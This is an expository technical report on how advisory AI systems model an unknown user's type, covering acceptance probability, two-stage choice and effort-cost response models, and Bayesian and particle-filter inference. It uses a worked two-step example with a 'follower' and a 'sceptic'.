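# Advising a person of unknown type: estimating the value of advice across possible users

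## The problem of advising someone whose type is unknown

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A programmer can discard a suggested edit, and a doctor can prescribe something other than the recommended treatment. Advice changes the outcome only if it changes what the person does, but the system often does not know what the person wants, how they would choose on their own, or how readily they take advice. One approach is to define a set of possible people, called types, and infer the person's type from their behaviour. The system then estimates how well each piece of advice would turn out for each type and gives the advice with the best value overall. The method uses decision theory to value choices and takes the idea of a type from game theory.

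Here, the assistant is the AI system, which gives advice but does not act on the task itself. The person (or user) receives the advice and chooses the action.

### The advising loop

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the example of an architect designing a house for new clients. She knows how to design a house, but she could not write down everything that would make this one a success. The assistant looks at the current design and suggests a change in the form "have you considered doing a", where a is an action. She considers the suggestion and changes the design, perhaps as suggested or perhaps in her own way. The assistant observes her change and the new design, revises its estimate of what she wants and how she makes decisions, and gives new advice. This continues until she is satisfied.

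The assistant cannot learn the person's type just by asking her, partly because her goal is tacit, so any description she gave would be inaccurate. She may also have biases (in De Peuter and Kaski's broad sense, which includes limited knowledge and a mistaken view of the problem), and people are mostly unaware of their own biases. The assistant has no record of her solving this problem before, because she never has. It therefore has to learn about her while helping her, which is what "zero-shot" in the title means. Older methods first learn the person's goal from choices or answers and then take over the task. An assistant that learns while it helps can concentrate on the uncertainties that matter for the decisions at hand.

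### A small task and two possible people

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) includes a task small enough to work through by hand. The person makes at most two choices, each between L (left) and R (right).

| State | If the person plays L | If the person plays R | What the person does unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The task ends with +0.5 | The person reaches the second state | Plays L |
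| Second state | The task ends with −1 | The task ends with +1 | Plays L or R at random, with equal chances |

The best plan is to play R twice. Dieckow and Murena imagine an inexperienced user who does not follow this plan. The user's caution makes some sense, because somebody who cannot count on finding the right move in the second state may be safer ending the task at once.

A person takes the advised action with probability α, the acceptance probability, and otherwise does what they would have done without advice. Suppose the person is either a "follower", with α = 0.9, or a "sceptic", with α = 0.2. The two types are otherwise identical, including in their rewards and unaided habits. The assistant has a correct description of the task, those habits and both values of α. The only thing it isn't told is which type it is advising, and it starts with odds of 1 to 1 between them. The same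 person then repeats the task, so the assistant can use what happens in one round to inform its advice in the next.

This reference adds the follower, the sceptic and the repetition to Dieckow and Murena's example, which has one inexperienced user with a constant α.

The assistant sees which action the person takes but not whether they accepted the advice. A sceptic who disregards the advice to play R in the second state may still play R by chance. In the start state, advising L has the same effect on the task as saying nothing, because both types play L there without help.

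### The terms and their symbols

The table describes a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in which choices follow one another. An MDP consists of

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

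In the small task, every action has a deterministic result and γ is 1. The rewards go to the person, and the assistant's only aim is to maximize the person's total reward.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The last column of the table is a policy, and so is "always play R". The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following a stated policy afterwards. The assistant's actions are pieces of advice, so its Q-value has advice in place of the action. If â is the advised action and θ is the person's type, then Q(s, â; θ) is the expected total reward when the assistant gives advice â in state s to a person of type θ and follows a stated advising policy afterwards. This total includes later rewards, so advice to play R at the start is worth much more if the person will also take good advice in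 the second state than if they will choose at random there.

A type θ is one hypothesis about whichever of the person's goals, biases, unaided behaviour and response to advice are unknown. In the small task, θ has two possible values and determines only α. De Peuter and Kaski's types are much richer because they combine a reward function with a set of biases. Each type has a response model, π(a | s, â; θ), which gives the probability that a person of that type takes action a in state s after advice â.

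The interaction history hₜ is the record of the states, the advice and the person's actions up to step t. The belief bₜ(θ) is the probability the assistant gives to type θ after that history. It starts at the prior, which here is 0.5 each for the follower and the sceptic. After each response, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the types more likely to respond that way.

The assistant needs the history because the current state may not show what happened earlier. Each round of the small task begins in the same start state, whatever the person did in the round before. A belief is a compact summary of that history, so Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) plan over pairs of a state and a belief in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*.

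Notation differs between papers, which can confuse readers of the originals. Zhu and colleagues write z where this report uses θ, and De Peuter and Kaski use θ only for the biases and ω for the goal.

### Why advising differs from acting

An assistant that acts can choose an action and get its consequences. An assistant that advises gets the consequences of whatever the person chooses to do. De Peuter and Kaski express this by building the person into the transition function:

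T(s′ | s, â; θ) = Σₐ π(a | s, â; θ) · T(s′ | s, a)

The probability that advice to a person of a given type leads to s′ is a sum over the actions the person might take. Each term is the probability that this type takes the action after the advice, multiplied by the probability that the action leads to s′. For the assistant, the person is thus part of the environment. Even in the small task, where each action has only one possible result, the result of advice is uncertain, and how uncertain it is depends on the type.

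The best action to take is not always the best action to recommend. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) point out that most recommendation algorithms find the best decision by assuming that people will carry it out exactly, which people often don't do. They cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%.

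Some overrides, though, improve on the advice. The merchants' overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were growing and lowered it for products in decline. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for items that fold or compress, and workers packed some orders into smaller boxes than it had proposed. Other workers apparently switched to larger boxes to save effort. People may reject advice because they have better information, have a different goal or simply distrust it, and these reasons call for different advice next time. Sun and colleagues (2022), who studied these warehouses, tried a simple version of this idea. They changed the recommendation for orders where workers were likely to overrule it, which cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

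De Peuter and Kaski also see a safety advantage in leaving the choice with the person. A system that acts on an uncertain guess about somebody's goal has to be cautious, because nobody can stop a mistake before it takes effect. An adviser can make bolder proposals, since the person can quickly turn down a bad one. But this gives little protection if the person adopts nine suggestions in ten, good or bad. It also depends on the person being able to tell good advice from bad, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that people always can. A sweeping rewrite of a program may be an improvement but take too much effort to check, while a smaller, less useful patch is easy to verify. In their model, the person tends to reject the hard-to-check proposal, which is safe but wastes the better idea.

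In several related lines of research, the AI system can act as well as advise. In "shared autonomy", a person gives commands, and the system infers the person's goal from them and acts on that inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build a shape that only the human knows. A robot that has guessed the shape can place the next block itself, whereas an adviser with an equally good guess still has to get the person to place it.

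### Where types and hidden goals come from

The word "type" goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Game theory in the 1960s dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs every player knew. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) wanted to treat cases such as two competing firms that do not know each other's costs. The obstacle was an infinite regress, because the first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it expects the second firm to expect about the first firm's costs, and so on.

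Harsanyi replaced these nested expectations with a lottery. In his model, chance draws each player from a population of types, where a type fixes everything relevant about the player: their payoffs, resources and information. Each player learns their own type but not the other's, and all of them know the probabilities of the draw. The original game then becomes one with known rules and a hidden chance move, which existing theory could handle.

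Like a game with unknown types, a model of advising treats the person's type as a random draw, but it usually doesn't model both sides' beliefs about each other. The assistant is uncertain about the person, but the person is typically modelled as a fixed rule for responding to advice, with no beliefs about what the assistant believes. This stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs at its first step. It is also a simplification, because a person who realises that the assistant is studying their responses might start to respond differently.

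Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, extended types to tasks with many steps. They treat a type as a "programme" that governs behaviour and may depend on the whole history, so a type can learn or reason about the other party. They also drop Harsanyi's assumption that everybody knows the list of possible types. Instead, a designer guesses some types, and the system computes probabilities over them. The follower and the sceptic are guesses of this kind, and a real person may fit neither. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which concerns recommender systems, defines a type as what the user intends during one session, so the same person can be a different type in the next.

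The second precursor is an assistant that treats the person's goal as a hidden part of the world. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2006) describes a kitchen where someone is cooking one of several dishes and the assistant does not know which. It models this as a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which some of the state is hidden. Each state combines the condition of the kitchen with the cook's goal, and the cook's actions are evidence about that goal. The assistant can carry out cooking steps itself as well as advise. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the general class "hidden-goal MDPs". *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) counts this class among the foundations of assistance games, in which a human and an AI system pursue an objective that only the human knows at the start.

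Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) picture a hidden-goal MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each possible goal, that all share the same states. At the start of an episode the assistant is placed in one of these MDPs but cannot see which. If it knew the goal, it would have an ordinary planning problem. Without that knowledge, the problem is very hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), even when the result of every action is certain. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. They call such cases pathological, so the result is more a reason to use approximations than a reason to give up.

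Fern and colleagues also describe three difficulties with the general problem. The person may act arbitrarily badly without help, may ignore help that would do them good, and may end up worse off because of the assistant. Their more tractable model, the "helper action MDP", excludes these difficulties by assuming that the person is competent, takes up useful help and loses nothing from useless help. The small task with the follower and the sceptic allows all three, as does most recent work on advising, which also leaves more of the person unknown. The hidden variable in Fern and colleagues' work was the person's goal. De Peuter and Kaski add the person's biases, while Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates how the person behaves unaided and how often they accept a suggestion.

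## Models of how different people respond to advice

A type has to specify every probability in the response model π(a | s, â; θ), even for states that the person would never reach unaided, so calling somebody "sceptical" is not enough to define one. The assistant needs these probabilities to plan and to learn from what the person does. If the person's goal is also unknown, the type has to include a reward function so that the assistant can tell which outcomes are good for this person.

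A large task has too many of these probabilities to list, so researchers choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Each setting of those numbers is a type. The three formulas below differ mainly in why a person turns advice down.

### Accept or fall back

The follower and the sceptic come from the simplest formula, which Dieckow and Murena use:

π(a | s, â; θ) = α · 1{a = â} + (1 − α) · πᵤ(a | s)

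The term 1{a = â} equals 1 if a is the advised action and 0 otherwise, and πᵤ is the fallback policy, which the person follows without advice. In the second state of the small task, a follower who hears "play R" plays R with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a sceptic does so with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the start state, where neither plays R unaided, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2.

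A type in this model consists of α and the numbers that describe the fallback policy. Dieckow and Murena's simulated users cross a grid towards a target, and each has a "preference map" that makes some landmarks attractive and others repellent. The fallback policy can be irrational to any degree, because the formula uses only the person's habits, not the reasons behind them. The acceptance probability can also vary with the state and the advised action, which would fit a person who takes advice on everything except one kind of move.

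Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who proposed an earlier version, deliberately do not specify why people deviate. Their fallback policy describes past decisions, such as the current standard of care in a hospital. They also prove that the same recommendations are optimal whether the person accepts at random, independently at each step and with average probability α, or is an adversary who chooses any degree of adherence from α upwards to make the outcome as bad as possible. Leaving out the reasons for deviating therefore matters less than one might expect.

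The proof for random acceptance assumes that decisions are independent over time, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list the case of linked decisions as unknown. Linked decisions are common. Someone who makes up their mind about a tool on the first day may go on accepting or refusing its advice for months. Types are one way to handle this. Given α = 0.9, the follower's decisions are independent, but an assistant that doesn't know α should treat each acceptance as a sign that more will follow.

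The formula's main omission is the quality of the advice. With a constant α, a follower who hears "play L" in the second state plays L with probability 0.95 and usually loses a point. Letting α depend on the advised action would fix this, but the assistant would then need a separate acceptance probability for each kind of advice, and the formula doesn't specify them.

The formula also depends on an assumption about what people do when they reject advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) make a different assumption in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In their task, a drone advises a soldier searching a town, and the soldier decides at each site whether to go straight in or send an armoured vehicle first. They assume that a person who doesn't accept the advice does the opposite. Under that assumption, a sceptic who hears "play R" in the second state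 plays R with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the assistant could raise this to 0.8 by recommending L. Bhat and colleagues call this a "reverse-psychology model" and say that future studies should consider others. The model is also hard to extend, because most tasks offer more than two actions, which leaves "the opposite" without a clear meaning.

### Two-stage choice

In De Peuter and Kaski's model, people refuse advice because they think they have a better idea. The person first chooses an action without considering the advice:

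P₁(a) = p(a) · exp(β₁Q̂(a)) / Σ_c p(c) · exp(β₁Q̂(c))

This is a softmax, a standard choice rule that favours better options without always picking the best one. Q̂(a) is the value the person believes action a has, and p(a) is how inclined they are towards that action before weighing its value. The parameter β₁ sets how reliably they pick the action that looks best to them. At β₁ = 0, perceived value has no effect on their choice, and when β₁ is large, they almost always pick the action they value most.

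The person then compares their choice with the advised action and switches with probability

P(a → â) = σ(β₂[Q̂(â) − Q̂(a)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two actions look equally good, the person switches half the time. They end up taking the advised action if they had already chosen it themselves or if they chose something else and switched.

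Suppose a person picks at random in the second state of the small task (β₁ = 0, with no prior inclination) but can compare two options once both are in front of them (β₂ = 1). R is worth 2 points more than L. If this person has picked L and hears "play R", they switch with probability σ(2) = 0.88, so they play R with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94. If the assistant wrongly advises L, the probability of L rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. The follower accepts good and bad advice equally, whereas this person chooses poorly without advice but judges advice fairly well. If the probability of switching were a constant α, whatever the gain, the two stages would reduce exactly to the accept-or-fall-back formula.

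De Peuter and Kaski assume that judging is easier than choosing. In one simulated task, planning a day trip, they set β₂ to ten times β₁ because the second stage involves only two options, while the first may involve dozens.

The hat on Q̂ matters most for representing biases. The person calculates values using their own picture of the task, which De Peuter and Kaski write as Ê and which can differ from the real task. An error in Ê affects both the person's unaided choices and how they judge the advice.

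The model represents anchoring, a reluctance to make large changes to an existing design, by removing options from the person's version of the task. In the day-trip task, the person chooses from 100 places to visit, but an anchored person never considers adding a place more than 500 metres from the current route. They will refuse a suggestion to add a museum 600 metres away, however much they would enjoy it. The assistant may still get them there by first suggesting a stop in between, which would bring the museum within 500 metres of the new route.

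In a second task, the person decides how much of each product to make, and optimism or pessimism is modeled as an error in the demand they expect. They plan for the mean plus θ standard deviations, where θ is here a single bias parameter. This bias can lead them to reject good advice for reasons that make sense given their beliefs, even though the refusal looks irrational from outside. Suppose a baker who sells 20 croissants a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4, gets good advice to bake 21. An optimist with θ = 1.5 plans for 26 customers and would reject the advice because it seems to mean turning five people away. A pessimist with θ = −1.5 plans for 14 and would reject it as wasteful.

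All users can also misunderstand the task in the same way. The simulated trip planners all judge by eye how a new stop would change their route, so the resulting errors are part of the response model but don't distinguish one type from another.

This model takes more computation than accept-or-fall-back. Predicting each response requires values for the person's options, which De Peuter and Kaski get by searching through the task as the person imagines it. The model also does not represent the effort of checking a proposal.

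### Costly evaluation

Zhu and colleagues put that work into the formula. Their assistant proposes a changed version of the current design, and the person accepts it with probability

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ · g(d)])

ΔV is how much more the person would value the proposed version than the current one. The distance between the two versions is d, and g converts this distance into effort. The parameter ρ sets how strongly effort counts against a proposal, and κ sets how decisively the person responds to the balance of gain and effort. A type combines a goal, which determines ΔV, with values of ρ and κ.

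In one of Zhu and colleagues' illustrations, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and ΔV = d. Larger changes bring more benefit here, but the effort of checking them grows faster.

| Distance d | Gain ΔV | Effort penalty ρd² | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | σ(0) = 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | σ(−1.5) = 0.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | σ(−4) = 0.02 |

The person will probably refuse the proposal at distance 3, even though it is three times as valuable as the one at distance 1. Someone with the same goal but ρ = 0.1 would accept it with probability 0.89. An assistant that models only goals would have to conclude that the first person refused because they disliked the proposal.

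The formula comes from a theory of bounded rationality in which departing from a habit takes mental effort. The person has a default response q, which is effortless, and chooses response probabilities p to maximize

Σ_y p(y)U(y) − (1/κ) · D_KL(p ‖ q)

Here y is either "accept" or "reject", U(y) is the value of the resulting design, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p departs from q. The solution makes p(y) proportional to q(y) · exp(κU(y)), which has the same form as De Peuter and Kaski's softmax. With only two responses, the log-odds of acceptance equal κΔV plus the log-odds of acceptance under the default.

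Zhu and colleagues add the effort penalty, which does not follow from the theory, by assuming that the default leans further towards rejection as the distance grows. They cite evidence that people prefer the status quo more strongly when a proposed change is larger, and that harder evaluations take more mental effort. The assumption is reasonable for a careful reviewer, but it excludes someone who approves a thousand-line change because it is too long to read. That person's default would lean towards acceptance as the distance grew.

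ΔV also enters the formula oddly, because a large distance makes the person more reluctant but no worse at seeing what a proposal is worth. With the settings in the table, a proposal at distance 3 would have a 99.6% chance of acceptance if its gain were 10 instead of 3. A person who could not check the proposal would have trouble telling a gain of 10 from a gain of 3. The formula thus describes the burden of checking better than it describes the mistakes people make when they can't check.

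The formula also assumes that the person either accepts the advice or rejects it and leaves the design unchanged, so they never make an edit of their own. Zhu and colleagues' broader framework allows richer responses. Distance must also be defined to suit the task. Zhu and colleagues' simulations count steps on a graph, but the difficulty of checking a code change may depend on which other parts of the program rely on it.

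| | Accept or fall back | Two-stage choice | Costly evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a type | α and the person's own policy | Goal, β₁, β₂ and errors in the person's picture of the task | Goal, ρ and κ |
| Biases it can represent | Any bias in unaided behaviour, without explaining it | Mistaken beliefs and options the person overlooks | Reluctance to accept changes that are hard to check |
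| Whether better advice is more likely to succeed | No, if α is constant | Yes, if the person sees the gain | Yes, unless the effort outweighs the gain |
| What happens after a refusal | The person follows their own policy | The person takes the action they first chose | The design stays as it was |

None of the three formulas allows advice to change what the person believes about the task. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) describes artificial agents that do learn from advice. In one simulation, an agent on a grid was about to move north when an all-knowing adviser suggested west. The agent treated the suggestion as evidence about the state of the grid and shifted its beliefs towards the west side, and its own policy then also chose west. An agent that obeyed every suggestion did just as well, but it needed more of them because it learned nothing from them.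 People often reason like the first agent. A driver whose navigation app proposes a detour may conclude that there is a traffic jam ahead, and then plan the rest of the trip differently without further help.

### Building the set of types

A formula defines a space of possible people, and the designer must choose which of them the assistant will consider. Sometimes the type of bias determines this choice. For example, De Peuter and Kaski treat anchoring as either present or absent in a person, and optimism as a matter of degree.

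A short list of named types, like the follower and the sceptic, is easy to understand, and the assistant can work out good advice for each type in advance. But a person with α = 0.5 is neither a follower nor a sceptic. A continuous range includes this person but requires much more computation, and in practice the assistant has to approximate the range with a finite set anyway. Zhu and colleagues use a grid of 36 values of ρ, 8 values of κ and 4 possible goals, which makes 1,152 types. De Peuter and Kaski's trip planners may or may not be interested in each of 20 topics, which gives more than a million possible sets of interests before counting budgets and biases. Their assistant tracks a random sample of 1,024 types, which they acknowledge could not cover every possible goal.

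How fine the set of types needs to be depends on how much the best advice varies between neighbouring types. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, when α is known, the best recommendations stay the same over whole intervals of α and change only at certain breakpoints. A designer could therefore treat people with α = 0.6 and α = 0.7 as one type if no breakpoint lies between them. This would make predictions of how often they accept somewhat less accurate, but it would not make the choice of recommendations any worse.

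Experts can choose what goes in the set, and De Peuter and Kaski allow for an expert to write the response model from suitable assumptions. The 500-metre limit is one such assumption, which turns a known habit of designers into a rule precise enough to simulate.

A second approach is to fit a model to data on earlier users. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) recorded people's decisions in a diabetes prediction task with three common forms of AI assistance. It fitted a model in which the assistance changes how much weight people give to different pieces of information, and this model predicted the decisions better than the alternatives it was compared with. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) instead uses a small neural network to predict the human's decision from the features of the case and the AI's prediction and explanation. The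 network has no input describing the individual, so it predicts the same response from every user to the same case, and a designer who wants to distinguish types of user also has to find how people differ.

Bhat and colleagues looked for such differences by clustering 45 participants, who each searched 100 houses with the drone's advice and rated their trust in it after every house. For each person, the researchers fitted four numbers: the starting amounts of good and bad experience, and how much each success or failure of the drone adds to them. They clustered people by their average trust and by how well the fitted model predicted their ratings, and found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high, predictable trust, "disbelievers" had low, predictable trust, and "oscillators" had trust that changed too quickly to predict well.

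The same three groups had already appeared in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), and they appeared again in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), with 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. This is decent evidence that the groups are more than an accident of one sample, although all three studies clustered people by the same two measures. However, the groups are incomplete as types for an advising assistant. They describe the trust people report, and Bhat and colleagues assume that the probability of accepting advice equals that trust. The oscillators are a group largely because the model predicts them badly, so knowing that someone is an oscillator does little to help an assistant predict what they will do next.

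A grouping is also useful only if it changes the advice. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) reports a possible example. People repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs while different assistants made suggestions, and the researchers sorted the users by hand into groups of 21 and 31. One assistant, which led people to try options they would otherwise have ignored, produced the best score for 57% of the smaller group but only 16% of the larger one. Sorting by hand makes it easy to find a pattern that will not recur with new users, so these two types are still a hypothesis to test.

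The third source is simulation, where the designer invents the people. Zhu and colleagues simulated all their users, as did De Peuter and Kaski. In the day-trip task, De Peuter and Kaski adjusted the range of β₁ until the simulated people chose well enough to benefit from help but badly enough to need it. They also gave the assistant nearly the same starting probabilities they had used to generate the people, so it never had to advise anyone with a bias those probabilities did not cover.

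## Inferring the type from the interaction history

After each response, the assistant multiplies the probability it had given each type by the likelihood, which is the probability that a person of that type would have responded this way. It then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1, a step called normalisation:

bₜ₊₁(θ) = bₜ(θ) · π(aₜ | sₜ, âₜ; θ) / Σ_θ′ bₜ(θ′) · π(aₜ | sₜ, âₜ; θ′)

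Suppose the assistant in the small task starts by advising R.

| Type | Prior | Likelihood of L | Prior × likelihood | Belief after L | Likelihood of R | Prior × likelihood | Belief after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 9/11 |
| Sceptic | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2/11 |

Odds are often easier to work with, because each response multiplies them by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here, L divides the odds of "follower" by 8, and R multiplies them by 4.5. If the assistant advises L instead, both types play L with certainty, so the ratio is 1 and the assistant learns nothing however often it repeats the advice.

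In the second state, a person who is told "play R" and plays L must have rejected the advice, so the odds of "follower" again fall by a factor of 8. Playing R multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. It is weak evidence that the person accepted the advice, because a sceptic who ignores the advice still plays R half the time.

The formula leaves out the outcome of the action. Once the assistant has seen the action, the outcome adds no information about the person's type, because it depends on what the person did, not on their type.

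A single response can mislead the assistant. One sceptic in five follows the first advice to play R, and the assistant then gives that sceptic a 9/11 chance of being a follower. Repeating the advice mostly fixes this. If the assistant advises R in each of the first five rounds, the five responses alone favour the true type by more than 10 to 1 in over 90% of cases, whichever type the person is.

This assumes that people respond to the advice itself and not to what the assistant will conclude from their response. Somebody who is tired of suggestions might refuse a good one to discourage more of them. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a likelihood for such people, who estimate what the assistant currently believes, work out how each possible response would change that belief, and favour responses that change it in a direction they like. Bayes'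 rule still works with this likelihood, but using it requires knowing what the person thinks the assistant believes and what they want it to believe.

### Computing the belief for many types

The assistant can do the calculation exactly on a grid of types by computing one likelihood per type after each response. This is manageable for the 1,152 types in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. But six traits with ten values each make a million types, and in De Peuter and Kaski's two-stage model each likelihood requires a search through the task as a user of that type imagines it.

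A particle filter replaces the full set of types with a sample. Each sampled type, or particle, has a weight, which the filter multiplies by the likelihood and then normalises, as above. The amount of computation then depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible types. De Peuter and Kaski's 1,024 sampled types are an approximation of this kind. But reweighting cannot add a type that the sample missed, and after many responses a few particles may have nearly all the weight.

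Inference is harder when part of what the assistant needs to know changes during the task. For example, someone's forgetfulness may be stable while what they have forgotten changes from minute to minute. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) infers both at once. Its simulated person walks through a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T is the right one. At each step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, and they plan sensibly around this weakness. With θ = 0.4, they look at the object several times before leaving. With θ = 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. With θ = 1, they skip the room and guess.

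The method is a nested particle filter. The outer particles are possible values of θ, and each of them has its own set of inner particles, which are possible states of the person's memory. When the person moves, the filter

1. simulates one step of forgetting in every inner particle, using the θ it belongs to;
2. works out what somebody with that memory would believe about the object;
3. multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that somebody with that belief would make the observed move.

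Each θ then gains or loses weight according to how well its memories, on average, explain the move. An exact calculation would sum over every possible sequence of memories, and the number of sequences grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The computation needed for each nested update, by contrast, grows only in proportion to the number of steps so far.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on people with 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true value. The error fell by 90% in the first 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30, which is two or three trips through the maze. In one run with θ = 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because those values produce similar behaviour. According to the paper's appendix, estimates were slower and less accurate for people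 who chose very randomly. A higher value of the randomness parameter τ means more random choices in the appendix but less random choices in the main text.

The errors are this small partly because the test was favourable. The true θ was always one of the 11 candidates, the filter had the correct map and the correct rule for forgetting, and no human took part.

The estimate does change which help is best, though. An assistant trained with this filter could stay silent, remind the person what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It rarely interrupted people with θ up to 0.3, gave more reminders and instructions to moderately forgetful people, and relied more on instructions when θ was 0.9 or above, since those people would forget a reminder almost immediately.

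### When the belief settles on the right type

Repeated updates multiply the likelihoods of all the responses so far. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call the result the product posterior and examine when it can be trusted. Their results concern software agents that interact with other agents, but the mathematics also applies to advice if a person behaves like one of the types.

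Their main guarantee requires that the other agent keeps one type throughout, that this type is in the set, and that no type starts with a prior of zero. Under these conditions, the predictions of the product posterior become arbitrarily accurate. However, an assistant can predict accurately without knowing the type. If it always advises L at the start of the small task, it predicts every response perfectly and still gives each type a probability of 1/2. The guarantee covers only the interaction that takes place, not how the person would respond to advice the assistant never gives.

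The interaction history can stop providing evidence before the type is certain. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an agent cooperates until the other side defects, then stops cooperating forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. If the agent stops at the first defection, a belief that started at even odds moves to 5/6 for the second type and stays there, because both types behave the same way from then on. Similarly, if a person switched off an assistant for good after one bad suggestion, it would remain uncertain how patient they had been.

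The product posterior fails if the type changes. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and a coin toss chooses between them at every step. Once both actions have occurred, each type's product includes a zero, so both types have probability zero and the belief is undefined. The sum posterior handles such cases by adding the likelihoods of the responses instead of multiplying them. In this example it converges to the correct probability of one half for each type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had earlier allowed for changing types in experiments with people, who might switch between several simple ways of playing.

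The sum posterior can also go wrong, by staying unsure of the person's type however much evidence accumulates. In the small task, if the person is a follower and the assistant keeps advising R at the start, each response adds an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to the follower's total and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 to the sceptic's. The belief in "follower" therefore settles at 0.82/1.08, or about 76%, whereas the product posterior would approach 100%.

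Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior learns the right probabilities if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and never choose at random. They argue that designers should avoid similar types anyway because these waste computation, which may be practical for software agents. But every response formula in the previous section violates both conditions, since it lets different types give the same response and makes responses partly random. The product posterior is therefore the better choice for a person with a stable type. Albrecht and colleagues also propose a "correlated" posterior for several agents whose types depend on one another, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents.

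### How much the prior matters

The choice of prior can matter even though a few responses can overturn it. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated two-player, two-action games. The learning agent had ten candidate types, which always included the true one when its opponent was of a fixed type. It often identified the type within 3 to 5 rounds and usually within 20, but the prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards.

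The prior matters because it determines the agent's first moves. The opponent adapts to those moves, so the game can develop differently before the agent knows whom it is facing. Planning far enough ahead lets the agent recover from a bad start. But a moderate increase in planning depth sometimes made the prior matter more, because the agent then noticed differences between types that a short-sighted agent would have ignored.

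This mechanism requires an opponent who remembers earlier interactions. The follower and the sceptic have a fixed α, so a bad first suggestion does not change how they treat the next one. Many people react to an assistant's early mistakes, which gives some reason to expect the same effect in advising, but the experiment involved no people.

Albrecht and colleagues also found that the agent got consistently higher payoffs when its prior favoured the types it could earn most against than when its prior was uniform. Such a prior expresses optimism, not an estimate of how common each type is. When the optimism was wrong, the agent soon corrected it. The same mistake might do more harm when made by an adviser whose early advice is expensive to follow.

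### Learning the prior from other people

Records of earlier users can show how common each type is. Suppose 100 new users of the small task hear "play R" at the start and 34 of them play R. If p is the share of followers, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p = 0.2. With this prior, a person who plays R at the first attempt has a 53% chance of being a follower, compared with 82% under even odds.

The calculation assumes that there are two types. The same 34 responses would be just as likely if everybody had α = 0.34. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant needs several responses from each person. In a mixture of followers and sceptics, about 19 in 100 people would play R in both of their first two rounds, compared with about 12 in a uniform population. The records therefore have to show which responses came from the same person, which makes them more sensitive.

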